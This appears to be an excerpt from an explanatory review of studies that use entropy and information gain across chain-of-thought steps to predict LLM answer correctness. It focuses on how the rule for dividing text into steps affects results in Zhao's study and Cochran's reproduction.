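*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) focuses on rises in uncertainty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one chain for each problem, and Zhao split it at markers such as "Step 2:". If a chain had no such markers, Zhao split it at blank lines or between sentences.

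After every step, the model wrote five continuations of up to 150 tokens each. The entropy of their final answers is zero if all five agree and 0.67 nats if they split three to two. Zhao called a chain monotone if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

On 300 GSM8K problems, 221 chains were monotone, meaning that entropy fell at every step. These were correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the rest. The total fall in entropy had almost no relationship with correctness (rank correlation −0.06). Zhao concluded that the consistency of the fall matters, not its total size.

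The first half of this claim also held in larger runs. On the full GSM8K test set, monotone chains were correct 93.2% of the time and other chains 81.7%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%, and accuracy fell with each additional rise in entropy, to 9.7% for chains with three or more.

The evidence for the second half is weaker, because Zhao reports the correlation for the total fall only in the 300-problem run. The model solved 63% of those problems but about 90% of the full test set they came from. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference, so something else about that run was probably different. Three more runs with other random seeds gave accuracy gaps of 5 to 14 percentage points instead of 22.

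The method also may not justify the roughly 1,500 tokens it uses per problem. Sampling three complete chains took 831 tokens, and when Zhao kept the same share of problems, choosing those where the three answers agreed most, 70.6% were correct. Zhao acknowledges this and presents the method as a low-compute diagnostic, not a replacement for voting.

Zhao tests segmentation by leaving out the ten chains with fewer than three steps, and finds the same 21.9-point gap. This doesn't divide any chain differently, so it can't show whether the result depends on the segmentation rule. Another of Zhao's results suggests that it might, because chains with at most three steps were monotone 81.2% of the time and those with six or more only 64.7%. Harder problems may explain part of the difference, but a longer trajectory also has more chances to rise and so stop being monotone.

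### What the reproduction found

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the study after preregistering it (publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs). The reproduction used the full GSM8K test set and MATH-500 with three ordinary instruction-tuned models and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model.

Cochran also changed several parts of the method. Most importantly, Cochran sampled the chain at a higher temperature, which makes the text more varied, and divided the text at blank lines. In the table, the accuracy gap is the accuracy of monotone chains minus that of the others, in percentage points. The last column gives the rank correlation between correctness and the total fall in entropy.

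| Model and test set | Problems excluded | Monotone chains | Accuracy gap | Correlation of total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 1.7% | 56.3% | 9.6 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.2% | 14.6% | 27.5 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 14.0% | 69.3% | 20.7 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 8.6% | 30.2% | 7.5 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.2% | 51.1% | 21.9 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 1.6% | 15.7% | 21.9 | 0.37 |
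| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 0.0% | 1.3% | 48.9 | 0.46 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 10.0 | 0.38 |

Zhao's main finding, that monotone chains are more accurate, held for all three ordinary models on both test sets. The accuracy gaps for Qwen were close to the 11.5 and 33.3 points in Zhao's full-scale runs. For all four models, chains with more rises in entropy were correct less often. The size of the largest rise mattered little, as Zhao also reported.

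The claim that the total fall is uninformative held only for Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K. Zhao had reported the correlation between total fall and correctness only for Qwen on GSM8K, so the reproduction is consistent with that result but shows that it doesn't generalize. On MATH-500, a larger fall went with correct answers for every model.

In all eight rows, the entropy at the last step alone separated correct from incorrect chains better than the monotone label did. For Qwen on MATH-500, the AUCs were 0.77 and 0.57. The final entropy therefore seems to matter more than whether entropy falls at every step. Part of this advantage comes from the method, because Cochran used the same five final answers to compute the last entropy and to decide whether the model was right. When a check on 100 problems judged correctness by the chain's own answer instead, the AUC of the last entropy fell from 0.77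 to 0.70, still well above the label's 0.54.

Zhao also found that the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap, which would make it possible to stop measuring early. In the reproduction, only Mistral on GSM8K reached that share. Its median trajectory had three points, so stopping after two changes would often have saved no measurements.

The results for the distilled model are weak evidence about monotone chains, because the model wrote only 17 of them on GSM8K and 3 on MATH-500. Its trajectories were long, so a rise could occur at many steps. The 600-token limit also cut off many of its chains before they reached an answer.

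### A prompt for single lines and a rule for blank lines

Cochran prompted the models to "Put each reasoning step on its own line," but the program split the text only at blank lines. If a model followed the instruction exactly, the program treated its whole chain as one step.

The analysis excluded every problem with fewer than two usable steps, because a trajectory needs at least two points to rise or fall. Exclusion rates ranged from 0.0% to 14.0%, with the highest for Mistral on GSM8K, at 185 of 1,319 problems. Qwen usually leaves blank lines, so far fewer of its problems were excluded. To find the cause, Cochran reran Mistral on 100 of the problems and kept the text. The rule excluded 14 of these chains, and all 14 had at least two steps when divided at single line breaks.

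The mismatch also affected the chains that remained. In the reruns, Mistral's median chain had 2 steps under the blank-line rule and 8 under the single-line rule. For Qwen, the medians were 7 and 25, so the trajectories for both models were much coarser than the written reasoning.

Segmentation may explain why Zhao found that 39.7% of Mistral's chains were monotone on 300 GSM8K problems, while Cochran found 69.3% on the full set. A chain of two or three steps has few points at which a rise could make it non-monotone. But segmentation is unlikely to be the only cause, because Qwen's share of monotone chains on GSM8K fell from 68.1% to 56.3% even though its trajectories were about equally long in both studies.

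Cochran also limited each chain to eight steps to save computation, since a 40-step chain would need about 205 continuations. All the text from the eighth paragraph onward became one step. Between 46% and 56% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains reached this limit, depending on how many tokens the model could write. In a chain of 20 paragraphs, the last step would contain 13 of them, and the score would not show any rise and recovery within that step.

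A third problem affects the total fall. The method has the model continue from each prefix, but a model that has already stated its answer often writes nothing more. There is then no answer to read, so the trajectory ends one step early and its last entropy leaves out the step that states the answer. In a sample of 100 chains, this happened in 65 of the 67 complete chains and in none of the 33 that had hit the token limit.

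The total fall in entropy is independent of the step boundaries only if every trajectory starts and ends at the same places. Here, the complete chains lost the step at which entropy would probably have been lowest, so their total fall looks smaller than it was. Complete chains are presumably correct more often. If so, the missing step weakened the correlation between the total fall and correctness, so it can't explain the high correlation on MATH-500. Cochran did not test this. A prompt that forces an answer would avoid the problem, because the model would have to state its answer again.

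The preregistered plan included an analysis with three other rules for dividing the text: single lines, sentences and blocks of 40 tokens. Cochran had not run this analysis when the paper appeared and calls its absence the most consequential omission. The reruns suggest that the single-line rule would bring back most of the excluded chains, but they don't show how it would affect the accuracy gaps or the correlations.

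### Studies that did change the rule

Other researchers have divided the same chains in more than one way and report that their conclusions held. But none of them measured information about the answer, so their results can't settle whether the division changes information-gain scores.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, averaged the entropy of the next token over each paragraph of a chain. The hypothesis in the title, which comes from linguistics, is that people spread information evenly through what they say. The researchers concluded that good reasoning is smooth, with few abrupt changes between neighboring steps, but uneven over the chain as a whole. To test this, they sampled five chains per problem and compared the accuracy they got by picking the smoothest chain with the accuracy they got by picking the least smooth.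 They did the same for evenness.

They then repeated the comparison with the text divided into blocks of 2,048 tokens and with the text divided at marker words such as "But" and "Wait". The table shows how often the result agreed with their conclusion across three models and three competitions with 30 problems each.

| Conclusion | Blocks of 2,048 tokens | Marker words |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth chains are more accurate | 0 of 9 (all tied) | 7 of 9 |
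| Uneven chains are more accurate | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 (2 tied) |

The table only partly supports Gwak and colleagues' description of the trends as stable. The results supported each conclusion well under one of the new rules but did not clearly support it under the other. The differences were often only one or two problems, and each comparison used a single run.

The nine ties probably come from the length of the blocks. A change counts as abrupt only if it is more than three standard deviations from the average change. Among n changes, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their average, so a chain needs at least eleven changes for any to count. With blocks of 2,048 tokens, that takes more than 22,500 tokens. All shorter chains have zero abrupt changes, so the test can't pick a smoothest or least smooth one. It therefore provides no evidence about smoothness, although a reader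 could easily mistake the identical accuracies for stability.

Chen and colleagues, who labeled steps by kind of thinking, divided 100 randomly chosen chains into sentences instead of paragraphs. This gave about 1.63 times as many steps, and they report that the main patterns were broadly the same. One pattern is that correct chains spend a larger share of their steps restating and organizing earlier results. Shares like this should be fairly stable, because if a paragraph of deduction is divided into three sentences, all three are usually deduction. Their information gains can still differ widely, for example 2, −1 and 0 bits. The test was also small. Only about 9% of the chains in the mathematical data were incorrect, so a sample of 100 would typically contain about nine incorrect chains to compare with the correct ones.

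In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared their program's step boundaries with those chosen by GPT-5 Mini. The program starts a new step at words such as "Therefore", "However" and "Finally", and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. On difficult science questions, the boundaries agreed 91.5% of the time for chains from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the boundary error was within 10% for 86.7% of the chains.

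This is good evidence that a program that uses little compute can find roughly the same steps as a language model. Banfi and colleagues used the steps to draw a graph of which ones depend on which, then used the graph to predict whether the final answer was correct. A few misplaced boundaries may do little harm there, but when each step is scored, one missing boundary is enough to hide a mistake. Every sentence in the pen problem is shorter than 100 characters, so a program with this minimum length would merge the misleading remark with a neighboring sentence.

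*ReCEval* comes closest to testing how the division into steps affects scores based on information about the answer. It compares single steps with runs of two and three, which is relevant because adding the gains of neighboring steps is the same as merging those steps. Longer runs made sound and altered chains much harder to tell apart.

### Scoring the smallest steps first

Because the gains of consecutive steps add up, a researcher doesn't have to choose a rule for dividing the text in advance. A researcher who measures the answer's probability after every sentence can calculate the gain of any block of whole sentences, such as a paragraph, without running the scorer again. The same works for entropy. Every blank line is also a line break, so if Cochran had measured Qwen's chains at single line breaks, the same data would have included the blank-line results.

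Smaller steps require more readings, about 25 instead of 7 for Qwen's median chain. The extra computation is manageable when the scorer only has to read a short answer, but heavy when every reading takes five sampled continuations. Steps can also be too small. If a prefix stops at "Twelve pens at 3 dollars each come to", the scorer has to give a final answer mid-sentence, and its response may depend more on the interruption than on the reasoning.
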